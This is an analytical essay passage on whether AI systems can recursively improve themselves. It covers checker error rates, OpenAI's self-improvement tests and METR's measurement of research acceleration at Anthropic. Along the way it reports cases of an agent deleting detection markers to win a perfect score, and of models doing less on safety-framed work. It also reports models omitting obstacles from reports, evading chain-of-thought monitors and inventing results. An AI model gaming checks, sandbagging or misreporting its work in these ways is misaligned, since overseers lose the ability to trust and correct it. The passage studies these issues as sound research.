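Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues suggest that rewriting the scaffold can enlarge this set while the weights stay fixed. For example, an agent might write a script that runs tests in isolation and keep using it, which would let it check repairs it could not check before. They assume that the weights still set a limit that no scaffold can raise. If both claims hold, an agent with frozen weights must eventually level off but could improve a great deal first, and a rule triggered only by changes to the weights would miss that improvement.

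The criterion follows from simple arithmetic, as Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues acknowledge. It is hard to apply to benchmark results because scores cannot exceed 100 per cent and must level off even if the agent's ability on harder tasks continues to rise.

In the first of the study's two data sets, two Claude models had four rounds each to repair 55 bugs from SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of SWE-bench. For the stronger model, Sonnet, the average gain in the share of tests passed fell from 15.6 points to 6.8 and then 2.9 over the three rounds of revision. For the weaker model, Haiku, it fell from 9.7 points to 3.6 and then 3.3. But the easy bugs were solved first, and work on a bug stopped once its repair passed, so each later round had fewer and harder bugs left.

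The second set came from 401 sessions of AI-assisted programming at a company. In 70 per cent of the sessions with more than one saved change, the amount of code altered shrank as the session went on. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues found the same pattern in 9,395 programming sessions from before AI tools existed. They conclude that the data show current practice levelling off but don't explain why. The cause could be a fixed set of reachable changes, or it could be that people who edit anything tend to make the large changes first and polish afterwards.

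Both sets also concern agents and people revising a piece of work, not agents rewriting their own scaffolds, so they provide little evidence about the hypothesis. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues proposed an experiment that would test it but did not run it. They would keep the model fixed and give it increasingly powerful scaffolds, ending with one in which it writes and keeps its own tools. At each step, they would check whether the new scaffold lets the model solve tasks it could never solve before.

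### When the checker accepts bad edits

How well any method that selects by score works depends on how often the score is wrong. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 edits to its own code, of which 100 are real improvements. If the checker accepts 95 per cent of the good edits and 5 per cent of the bad ones, it accepts 95 good edits and 495 bad ones, so only about 16 per cent of the accepted edits are improvements.

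In general, if a share p of the edits are good, and the checker accepts a share a of the good ones and b of the bad ones, the share of accepted edits that are good is

pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

If the checker accepts only 0.1 per cent of bad edits, it lets through about 10 of them along with the 95 good ones, so about 91 per cent of the accepted edits are improvements. Accepting every good edit instead of 95 per cent of them would raise the original 16 per cent only to 17. When good edits are rare, the share of accepted edits that are improvements depends mostly on how often the checker accepts bad ones.

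Once the easy improvements run out and only one edit in a thousand is good, about 49 per cent of the edits the stricter checker accepts are good, down from 91 per cent. A checker that is good enough at the start of a run may therefore be inadequate later.

The damage from accepting a bad edit depends on which agents the system keeps. The Darwin machine deliberately keeps weak agents and can go back to an earlier one, so a bad edit mostly wastes computing time. In a system such as ELITE, which keeps a single line of agents, every later version inherits the mistake unless another edit happens to remove it.

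Chance alone can make a bad edit look good. Suppose a search produces 80 agents, each with a 50 per cent chance of solving each of 60 tasks. The typical agent will solve 30, but the luckiest will probably solve about 39, or 65 per cent. Anyone who reported that agent's score would claim a gain of 15 percentage points where there was none. Zhang and colleagues reduced this risk by testing their best agents on 200 tasks, and Darzi and colleagues did so by scoring the final agent on problems not used in the search.

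Checkers can also reject good work. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues wrote their own program for scoring repairs and tested it on 50 repairs they knew to be correct before using it. It rejected 23 of them. Without this test, they would have blamed the model for their program's mistakes. In the example with 10,000 edits, if a checker accepted good edits at the same rate, 54 per cent, and still let through 5 per cent of bad ones, about 10 per cent of the accepted edits would be good.

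### Raising the score without doing the task

So far these errors have been accidental. An agent that can edit its surroundings may also find a change that raises the score without improving the work. In a further experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to make agents less likely to claim they had used tools when they had not. They scored agents with a program that looked for certain markers in the record of each session. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers, against its instructions, so the program had nothing left to detect. The agent need not have intended to deceive anyone, because a search that rewards high scores will keep any change that produces one.

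In the main experiments, the model that proposed improvements could see the hidden tests for the tasks an agent had failed, so it could have suggested code that simply gave the expected answers. Zhang and colleagues read the records and edits and found no sign of this. Reading them was practical for 80 agents but would be much harder for a system that made thousands of edits a day. Cheating of this kind also occurs outside self-improvement, as in AISI's cyber evaluations.

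Defenders of the third premise can reply that all this calls for better checkers, and that AI systems are becoming good at building them. An AI with human-level skill at testing could write tests for cases that existing ones miss and try the scoring program on repairs known to be correct or incorrect. It could also look for ways to tamper with the score before the search finds them. Such improvements to checkers are practical. In its search of the Linux kernel, OpenAI added an automatic check for a kind of false success that human reviewers had caught.

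This reply is right about errors in judging a single task, provided somebody can state what a correct result is. Better checking would let fewer bad edits pass, and the calculation above shows how much that would help. But better checking would not make 60 tasks representative of all the work an agent might do. The Darwin and Huxley agents in Ren and colleagues' comparison could have fixed all their bugs without cheating and still been no better at anything else. More varied tasks would help, but somebody has to choose them, and each one adds to the cost of every test.

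The choice of tasks also limits what these agents can become good at. Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent with a higher coding score is better at rewriting itself. That is plausible for a scaffold, because rewriting one is ordinary programming. None of the benchmarks in these experiments tested whether an agent could find a better way to train a neural network.

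## Whether skill at checking code carries over to AI research

Finding a better way to train a neural network requires choosing a research question, designing experiments that could answer it, running them and judging what the results show. If human-level skill at checking software carried over to this research, the third premise (that whoever can check changes can find improvements) would hold for the weights as well as for the code around them.

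In Schlak's *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* (2026), Zitong Yang calls verification "the real gap" on the way to autonomous systems. Yang defended a doctoral thesis on self-improving AI at Stanford University in March 2026 and was about to join OpenAI when Der Spiegel interviewed him in June. An AI that can't tell whether its latest change is good or bad has nothing to build on, so its self-improvement may stop after one round. The second gap Yang names is that today's models can't break a very broad goal into smaller ones by themselves, so people still decide which part of the code an AI should improve.

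Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, put more weight on the second kind of skill. They argue that an agent must do more than raise a score to choose its hypotheses, decide what evidence would settle a question, or recognise that it should start again.

The two sides partly mean different things by "checking". Suppose an agent reports that a new training method lowers the error of a small network by 1 per cent. A software checker can confirm that the code carries out the method, that no test examples leaked into the training data, and that a second run gives the same number. It can't determine whether the gain will hold in a network a thousand times larger, or whether the experiment was worth its computing time. An agent could be perfect at checking the code and still be poor at judging these research questions.

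Benchmarks mostly measure the first kind. The writer Ramez Naam points out in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that a benchmark needs tasks a program can mark as passed or failed, which favours tidy tasks over the messier ones in real work.

### OpenAI's two levels and five tests

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research, as shown either by an agent that surpasses human research scientists or by a generation's worth of model progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Buntz (2025), in *OpenAI framework*, quotes the framework's warning of a "major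 acceleration in the rate of AI R&D".

High therefore describes a system that helps as a good engineer would, and only Critical requires one that can direct research itself. OpenAI has asked its own staff a question very close to the High definition. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that 27 of 28 researchers would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024.

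OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra and a lighter model, GPT-6.2 Sol, on 17 November 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*. OpenAI rated both models Critical in cybersecurity. Astra was also the first model OpenAI had released to reach High in self-improvement, a level Sol did not reach. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, quotes the descriptions of the five self-improvement tests in his review of the models' system card.

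| Test | What the model has to do | Is it a checking task? |
|---|---|---|
| Internal Research Debugging | Find out why an OpenAI experiment failed, from its code and logs | Yes |
| KernelGen 1P | Write a kernel for an OpenAI chip that gives the same output as a reference version in less time | In part: an exact check exists, but the model has to find the faster version |
| NanoGPT | Reduce the time it takes to train a small language model to a set accuracy | No, though a measurement confirms the result |
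| PostTrainBench Lite | Improve a trained model on a given task by training it further, within a fixed budget | No, though a measurement confirms the result |
| MLE-Bench Revised | Train and refine a model on data from a competition | No, though its predictions on unseen examples give a score |

OpenAI groups the first two as "Initial Stage" tests and the other three as "Secondary Stage". The later tests are closer to research, since a model has to think of changes and try them to make a network train faster. But all five supply the goal and a way of measuring success, and none requires the model to decide what is worth studying. Mowshowitz calls the NanoGPT result a huge jump and thinks the tests are good enough only when combined with the experience of people who use the model at work.

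### Sol and Astra on either side of the line

The two GPT-6.2 models are close to a natural experiment, because they differ little in the skills that the first premise concerns, yet only Astra reached High in self-improvement. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad por el riesgo* (2026) reports that, on a test of recent flaws in Chrome and its JavaScript engine, Astra ran code of its own choosing in 53.5 per cent of attempts and Sol in 50.5 per cent. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* puts Sol within half a point of Astra on a coding benchmark, FrontierCode 2.0.

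The older GPT-6 Astra is a third model rated Critical in cybersecurity but below High in self-improvement. It scored 31.5 per cent on the same test of exploiting browser flaws. Sol scored 19 points higher and is still below High in self-improvement.

These ratings show that a model can have security skills in the highest rated class without helping researchers enough to be rated High in self-improvement, but they don't show that the two abilities are separate. Each rating divides a continuous scale at one point, so Sol may have narrowly missed High. The thresholds may also differ in difficulty. A single general ability could explain both ratings if High in self-improvement requires more of it than Critical in cybersecurity.

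The evidence for separate skills would be stronger if one model were better at checking and the other at research, but Astra leads Sol at both. An earlier set of OpenAI tests, which covered debugging, kernels, training methods and improving another model, showed a similar pattern. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 16.2 points above GPT-5.5 on the combined index, with the smaller GPT-5.6 models in between. Models from one company also probably share much of their training, so comparing them can't show what would happen if a developer trained a system intensively to check software and gave it little practice in research.

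### Which research tasks agents finish alone

OpenAI has also measured how well its agents do the work its researchers give them. Its November update, *Research acceleration* (2026), estimates that agents completed 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The share differs greatly between kinds of work. Two of the figures below come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, and the rest come from OpenAI's summary.

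| Kind of task | Share that agents completed alone |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

The agents are best at monitoring training runs, which is a kind of checking because the agent watches measurements such as the network's error for signs that something has gone wrong. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports the same tendency for broader categories between August and October, with 69 per cent for communication, 58 per cent for analysis and 43 per cent for building research infrastructure. On these figures, agents watch and explain existing work more reliably than they build new things.

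The bottom row is surprising, because serving code is one of the parts of an AI system that can often be checked exactly. A likely reason is that exact checks help most when a system can submit thousands of candidates and throw away the failures, as AlphaEvolve does. A researcher who delegates a piece of serving code wants one finished program that works with everything around it, and much of what makes that program acceptable falls outside any equivalence check. The result suggests that agents still fall short in ordinary engineering, regardless of their research judgement.

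These rates are estimates for real assignments, and OpenAI also estimated how long each assignment would have taken a person. Unlike benchmark scores, the rates depend on what researchers choose to delegate. Suppose agents always complete 79 per cent of monitoring tasks and 25 per cent of serving tasks. If monitoring grows from a tenth of their assignments to four tenths, their overall success rate rises from 30 to 47 per cent without any improvement in the agents. The overall rate can also understate improvement if researchers delegate harder tasks as the models get better. OpenAI warns that changes in what researchers delegate may explain part of the rise.

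Some outcomes are also hard to classify. The Rundown AI, a newsletter, noted that the success charts in OpenAI's previous report, from September, left out uncertain cases. If 20 of 100 tasks had uncertain outcomes and agents succeeded at 46 per cent of the other 80, the true rate for all 100 could be between 37 and 57 per cent. TechRadar adds that work that looks complete can contain mistakes that take a person a long time to fix.

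Success rates don't show who chose the task. For its September report, OpenAI sorted its agents' activity into six phases of research, from choosing a direction to communicating the findings. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that use of agents grew between January and August but that high-level planning remained rare. Agents may plan badly, or researchers may just prefer to do the planning themselves.

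OpenAI's interviews with its researchers are more direct evidence. According to Infobae, those who worked on pre-training, the long first stage of training, credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, they said they had worked out some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited it with key insights, and another said that his idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers who worked on later training and safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named for both models. Several said that agents lack "research taste", the sense of which ideas are worth testing. One colleague had no confidence that people would keep their lead in ideas for long.

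### Two unpublished papers

None of these reports comes from an independent test of whether an agent can do a research project from start to finish. Kirgis and colleagues ran such a test in the summer of 2026. They wanted to include open-ended questions, which automatic benchmarks exclude, and to judge the work more reliably than ordinary peer review does. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees assess the same papers, and the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

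Kirgis and colleagues use the term "shadow evaluation" for a test in which an agent works on the central question of a good paper that hasn't been published yet, so the answer isn't online or in the agent's training data. The original researchers then grade the agent's version as they would a conference submission.

The first question was how far anyone can control a language model's "persona", the character traits it shows. The second was how to build a detector that warns when a model that makes predictions from tables receives data unlike its training data. Each agent used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, a separate allowance for AI chips, its own computer and web access. It could also consult three outside AI reviewing tools and a second agent that saw only the finished paper and reviewed it like a referee.

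The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented machines that kept crashing. Most of the study's collaborators had expected them to get stuck at this stage. But the experts rejected both papers, scoring the one on personas 2 out of 6 and the one on tables 1 out of 6.

Both experts found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own. The problems began when the early experiments failed. The agent working on tables tried and dropped six approaches within fourteen hours, then spent most of the remaining time arguing that no signal inside the model would give a better detector. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed it, called this "a huge leap", since a few failed attempts don't show that every attempt must fail. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Kirgis and colleagues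 also found that the agents ignored instructions, including the page limit, and left more than half of their model budgets unspent.

The reviewing agent's record is directly relevant to Yang's claim. Like Nguyen, it objected that the failure of six hand-designed statistics did not establish the paper's conclusion. Over at least fifteen rounds, it never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding qualifications and narrowing their claims, and neither started over. The reviewer found the main faults, but this did not help the agents find a better experiment.

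However, that checker usually gave a "weak reject" to papers that the experts rejected outright, and it listed fatal faults among minor ones, so the agents treated them alike. Because both papers were bad, a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that a dependable judge of research could bring fast progress if developers used it in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding outputs that score well. Yang could therefore still be right about training, even though checking helped these agents little during the task.

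Two failures in two attempts are weak evidence of how often agents would fail. An agent that could succeed on half of all such questions would fail twice in a row a quarter of the time. At the usual 5 per cent significance level, two failures rule out only success rates above about 78 per cent. The records of what went wrong are more informative than the count, particularly because most of the same faults appeared when the second question was repeated with GPT-5.6 Sol in its own scaffold. That agent used more realistic data but exhausted its budget in just over two days.

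There are other reasons for caution. The experts knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. The team's leading members disclose that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The agents had to produce a paper and could not report failure instead. The team could not properly test Anthropic's stronger model, Fable 5, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its ability to do advanced AI research. OpenAI has since released two generations of Astra.

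It is also unclear how much AI progress depends on research of this kind. In July 2026 OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later training of a smaller model, Luna, and saved its researchers several weeks. Work like that has a clear target and a score. Kirgis and colleagues accept that if enough progress comes from improving scores on known measures, an AI could speed up research considerably while people continue to choose the questions.

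### Why a skilled checker may not be a faithful one

Even an agent with good research judgement is useful as a checker only if it applies that judgement in full and reports what it finds. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra applies its judgement less fully to some tasks than to others. It marked the model's work against a hidden rubric, a list of things a good solution should include. The model completed about 10 per cent of the items when OpenAI framed the tasks as safety research and about 16 per cent when it framed them as capabilities work, which aims to make AI more able. If the same gap appeared in daily use, capabilities researchers would get about 1.6 times as much from the model as safety researchers.

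An agent that is good at finding flaws can still leave one out of its report, and the better it understands how reviewers work, the less likely they are to notice. Training may encourage omissions if people or automatic graders give higher marks to reports that sound successful. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's system card as saying that both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when they reported their work. The card also lists misleading accounts of experiments among the ways a model could corrupt later research, because such accounts may look like ordinary work and pass automatic checks and human review.

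The gap between 10 and 16 per cent has several possible explanations. Training may have left the model with a tendency to do less on safety research than it could. The word "safety" may also lead it to add warnings or avoid steps that look risky. Its training data may contain more examples of capabilities work, which would make that framing a better cue for useful methods. Or the framing may change how the model interprets the task, so that it does sensible things that the rubric doesn't count. The gap could also be due to chance, as in any comparison of this size. Detecting a six-point gap clearly would take about 250 independent items under each framing, and more if items from the same task tend to succeed or fail together.

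Experiments could distinguish between some of these explanations. If caution is the cause, the missing items should be mostly the risky ones. If unfamiliarity is the cause, a few worked examples of safety research should narrow the gap. If the model is holding back, it might do better when it expects somebody to repeat the work. None of these results would be conclusive, partly because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. The system card reports more signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra than in its predecessor. It also reports that in some tests the new model was better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before it answers).

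In the shadow evaluations, by contrast, the agents mostly reported their failures honestly. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating. Subordinate agents invented or misreported results five times, but the lead agent caught every case before the final draft.

A developer who doubts an AI checker can plant known faults in both kinds of research and compare how many it reports in each. A sound proof checker makes this unnecessary for formal proofs. No such program exists for checking whether an experiment fairly tested an idea, so people who rely on an AI's verdict on that question have to trust it or repeat enough of the work to check it.

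## When improvements would speed up further improvement

Suppose an AI system takes over all the checking in a research laboratory and does it instantly. If checking used to take 30 per cent of research time, a project that took 100 days now takes 70, so research runs 1/0.7, or about 1.4, times as fast. Even better checking can't raise this figure, because the other 70 days of work remain. This is Amdahl's law, which also limited what AlphaEvolve's faster kernel could do for the training of Gemini. If a share f of the work becomes s times as fast, the whole becomes

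1 / (1 − f + f/s)

times as fast. With f at 0.3, making checking ten times as fast gives 1.37, which is already close to the limit of 1.43.

The fourth premise, that improvements make further improvements easier, needs more than a single gain of this size.

### Trying more ideas because checking is cheap

Amdahl's law assumes that researchers go on doing the same work in the same proportions. If checking takes little effort, they will probably try ideas that were not worth the trouble before. Trying more ideas gives them a better chance of finding one that works, just as more proposals do in an automatic search. According to Luisa Rodriguez, a podcast host at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, an Anthropic researcher said that colleagues had found promising directions because they could "spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". The extra ideas are likely to be worse on average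 than the ones a team would have tested anyway, so each adds less.

Productivity estimates based on code depend heavily on such adjustments. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each produced eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that if each line were worth as much as before, a researcher's total output would have more than doubled under every economic model he tried. He notes that others at METR disagree.

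Suppose coding once took half of a researcher's time. If all research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, instant coding could at most double the output of both, a point made in a comment on Kwa's note. An eightfold rise in code therefore means that people changed how they work, or that much of the new code is worth less. In a common model that lets people substitute code for other work, eight times the code with the same amount of everything else gives 2.8 times the research (8^0.5). This assumes that a new line of code is worth as much as an old one, which is the weakest part of the argument because AI agents write long programs at almost no cost.

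### When each doubling comes sooner than the last

Whether one gain leads to another depends on how quickly research gets harder. Economists who study this use a number r, the returns to research. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. Software efficiency here means how much AI work a developer gets from a given amount of computing power. In symbols, efficiency S grows with cumulative effort E as

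S ∝ E^r

Now suppose that AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. Software that is twice as efficient then runs twice as many AI researchers, so research effort per month is proportional to S. The time between doublings follows in four steps:

1. To double efficiency, cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). This is 1.78 if r is 1.2 and 2.69 if r is 0.7.
2. The next doubling needs growth by the same factor from a larger base, so it takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort.
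3. That effort arrives twice as fast, because efficiency has doubled.
4. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r)/2, or 2^((1−r)/r), times as long as the one before.

The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes a year.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for the first ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 4 months | 6.3 years |
| 1.0 | 1 | 1 year | 10 years |
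| 0.7 | 1.35 | 14.5 years | 53.5 years |

The loop speeds up only if r is above one. If r is below one, each step takes longer than the last, though the loop never reaches a fixed ceiling as Yudkowsky's compiler does. With r at 1.2, the formula gives infinitely many doublings within about nine years. Physical limits would prevent this, and r would probably fall as researchers used up the easier discoveries.

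Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. The research institute Epoch AI put r at about 1.4 for training efficiency in computer vision, but only about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden's 2025 study for the research organisation Forethought, *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, used a central estimate of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Each doubling would take 2.8 times as long as the last at the bottom of that range, and 0.6 times as long at the top. The central estimate suggests that progress would speed up, but the range also allows for it to slow down.

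The formula also fully applies only when AI does all the research. While people still do much of it, doubling the software's efficiency does not double the total research effort, so the feedback is weaker.

### Computing power for experiments

These estimates come from years when researchers' computing power was also growing. Some of the progress that the formula attributes to researchers may have come from larger and more numerous experiments. If so, r is lower for research effort alone, and a company that doubled its AI researchers without buying more chips would gain less than the estimates imply.

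Sceptics about a fast loop think computing power would soon become the bottleneck, because extra AI researchers would have to share the same chips. If experiments take up 60 per cent of a project's time and cannot run any faster, even instant thinking and coding would make research only 1.67 times as fast.

However, more efficient software lets the same chips run more experiments, and better researchers waste fewer. If bugs spoil a tenth of all experiments, for example, a system that finds every bug before the run starts raises the number of useful experiments by 11 per cent. But some methods that work in small networks fail in large ones, so researchers may need to test methods in networks close in size to the best current models, which keep growing.

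*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, 2025) estimates how easily AI companies could replace computing power with research labour, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. In the paper's basic model, the two are good substitutes, so extra AI researchers could make up for a shortage of chips. In a version that accounts for the growing size of the largest AI models, the two are complements, and each is of little use without the other. The choice between these versions depends on whether useful experiments have to be large, which Whitfill and Wu could not determine from their data.

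### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Direct measurement of a company that uses AI heavily avoids some of these assumptions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study so far. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, held about 15 interviews, and examined test scores of unreleased models, records of training and computing use, and internal surveys. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says that their time was equivalent to two and a half full-time people and that METR took no payment.

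METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's finding that the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Drawing on other evidence as well, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

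Much depends on models the public has not seen. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* names three, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training them between July and October 2026. The best estimate was lower before METR added the newest internal results. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's document on its model Haiku 5.5 had given 1.7.

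METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power Anthropic uses for training did not cause the acceleration. That computing power was still growing, though no faster than before, so the study does not show what would happen if the growth stopped. METR attributes perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, with much uncertainty, and thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

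AI contributed mainly by assisting people. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports METR's finding that AI working entirely on its own could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training. But METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon matter more.

In informal polls, staff who used the strongest internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company equally. The answers could still be consistent with a doubling, since research would run 1.85 times as fast if a model made half of a researcher's work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged.

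Staff may also mean different things by "productive". Anthropic had earlier reported a fourfold productivity gain from its model Mythos. Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems, defined this claim precisely in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. The claim would be true if Anthropic would be equally content to keep its AI assistance or to lose all of it and have every technical employee work four times as fast at everything, from coding to meetings. Redwood considered a gain of that size very unlikely.

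### Disputes over the doubling

The benchmark result depends on how METR calculated it. Bot Mutiny reports that different reasonable choices gave estimates between 1.1 and 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. It suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

The philosopher Toby Ord reached 1.4 by different reasoning. Mythos came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. If that happened with Mythos, the remaining scores show a smaller change of pace. The point is a good one, because a few strong models can make a trend line steeper without any lasting change in the rate. Mowshowitz replies that this reading fits the released models but not the full set that includes internal ones. Buck Shlegeris, an AI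 safety researcher whom Rodriguez also cites, says that the scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, but were the main part of its evidence that Anthropic allowed it to publish.

Outsiders can't test that second reply. METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations even for people who saw it. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who agreed with many of METR's conclusions. He accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, but said publishing the causes could show other companies how to go faster. He promised Anthropic's own analysis "in the coming weeks". Rodriguez reports that the company has since told investors it has crossed its own threshold for research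 acceleration.

The index also covers tasks that are easy to mark, and progress on vaguer work may have accelerated less. METR warns that the earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would make the later one look faster. The index could also understate the acceleration. METR notes that mathematics scores have not risen much faster than before, although AI systems have begun to solve famous open problems.

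Before the report, many specialists expected a smaller effect. Early in 2026, *My picture of the present in AI* estimated that AI had made research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times as fast, up from 1.4 at the start of the year. If engineering takes half of research time, research as a whole was only 1.23 times as fast. Ryan Greenblatt, who studies AI risk, had expected a speed-up of between 1.15 and 1.3 for the year and says he was seriously wrong. His change of mind is some evidence of a larger effect, though he had no access to the missing evidence either.

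### Whether the loop could sustain itself

In a September 2026 essay for the newsletter Noahpinion, Ramez Naam argued that fully autonomous recursive self-improvement would not necessarily run away. He estimated from the best data then available that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He still expects very rapid progress, and says he could be wrong.

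Naam supports his doubts with evidence on autonomy. Over the first seven months of 2026, OpenAI's agents could complete research tasks alone 80 per cent of the time only if the tasks would take a person about 15 minutes or less. On coding benchmarks, METR had put the same measure at three hours for an early version of Mythos. Naam also cites Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which sorts the company's AI research by how much of it Claude does. The share that Claude leads, under human supervision, rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. AI leads or collaborates on over 90 per cent of the tasks but completes none with full autonomy.

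Anthropic used its own models to make the index's ratings, which weakens the index as evidence for either side of the argument. Claude's share of the progress may also differ from the share of tasks it leads, because a few ideas can matter more than thousands of routine runs. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extends the graph to nearly full automation by the end of 2027, but he is projecting from less than a year of data, and the last tasks to be automated may be the hardest.

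METR's report weakens the inference that limited autonomy implies a weak feedback loop. Agents that rarely finish a long task alone can still make the people who use them much faster, and METR attributes most of the current effect to this kind of help. However, the report does not refute Naam's estimate, because progress could run at twice the old pace even if the loop could not sustain itself.

We can make a rough comparison using k, the ratio of each further gain to the one before. If an initial gain g comes from outside the loop, the total gain is g/(1 − k), and the share that comes from feedback is k. A loop sustains itself at k = 1, so if Naam's "stronger" refers to k, his estimate puts the present value between 0.1 and 0.2.

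On METR's figures, progress now runs at 1.9 times the old pace. AI accounts for 80 per cent of the extra 0.9, or 0.72, which is 38 per cent of the present pace. This gives a k of 0.38, which would have to be 2.6 times as large to reach one. The table repeats the calculation for other estimates of the pace, keeping AI's share of the acceleration at 80 per cent.

| Present pace compared with the old one | Share of present progress due to AI | Factor by which the loop would have to strengthen |
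|---|---|---|
| 1.3, a low figure that would not surprise METR | 18% | 5.4 |
| 1.4, Ord's reading | 23% | 4.4 |
| 1.9, METR's estimate from benchmarks | 38% | 2.6 |
| 3.0, a high figure that would not surprise METR | 53% | 1.9 |

Naam's range therefore holds only if the acceleration was near the bottom of what METR considers plausible. His broader claim, that the loop was not yet strong enough to sustain itself, holds in every row. These estimates of k are rough, partly because some of AI's contribution may come from Anthropic spending more on computing power for its agents. That spending is an outside input rather than feedback, so correcting for it would lower k. The estimates also leave out gains that the newest models have yet to produce, which would raise k.

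It also treats k as fixed, though k may rise as AI takes on more of the research. METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power for the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study, and it is not confident in the result. Rodriguez describes a future in which the pace keeps rising, so that two years of progress take six months, then three months, then six weeks. A steady doubling is hard to distinguish from the start of such an acceleration with only a year of scores and an interval from 1.5 to 2.8 for the average pace.

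### How much of the acceleration comes from checking

METR's published figures do not separate checking from writing code, running experiments or suggesting ideas. Amdahl's law gives a rough upper limit for the time that faster checking saves directly. If checking took 30 per cent of research time and AI made it instant, the gain would be 0.43, or about 60 per cent of AI's contribution of 0.72 in METR's figures. But Anthropic says that its engineers still direct and review what Claude writes, so checking is far from instant. If AI has made checking twice as fast, the gain is 0.18, or about a quarter of AI's contribution. Both results depend on the assumed 30 per cent.

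The timing suggests that writing code mattered more, at least at first. Rodriguez notes that the faster pace began in October 2025, about when Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. The strongest results in security testing came in 2026. But the two skills are hard to separate, because an agent that works for hours without help has to find and correct many of its own mistakes.

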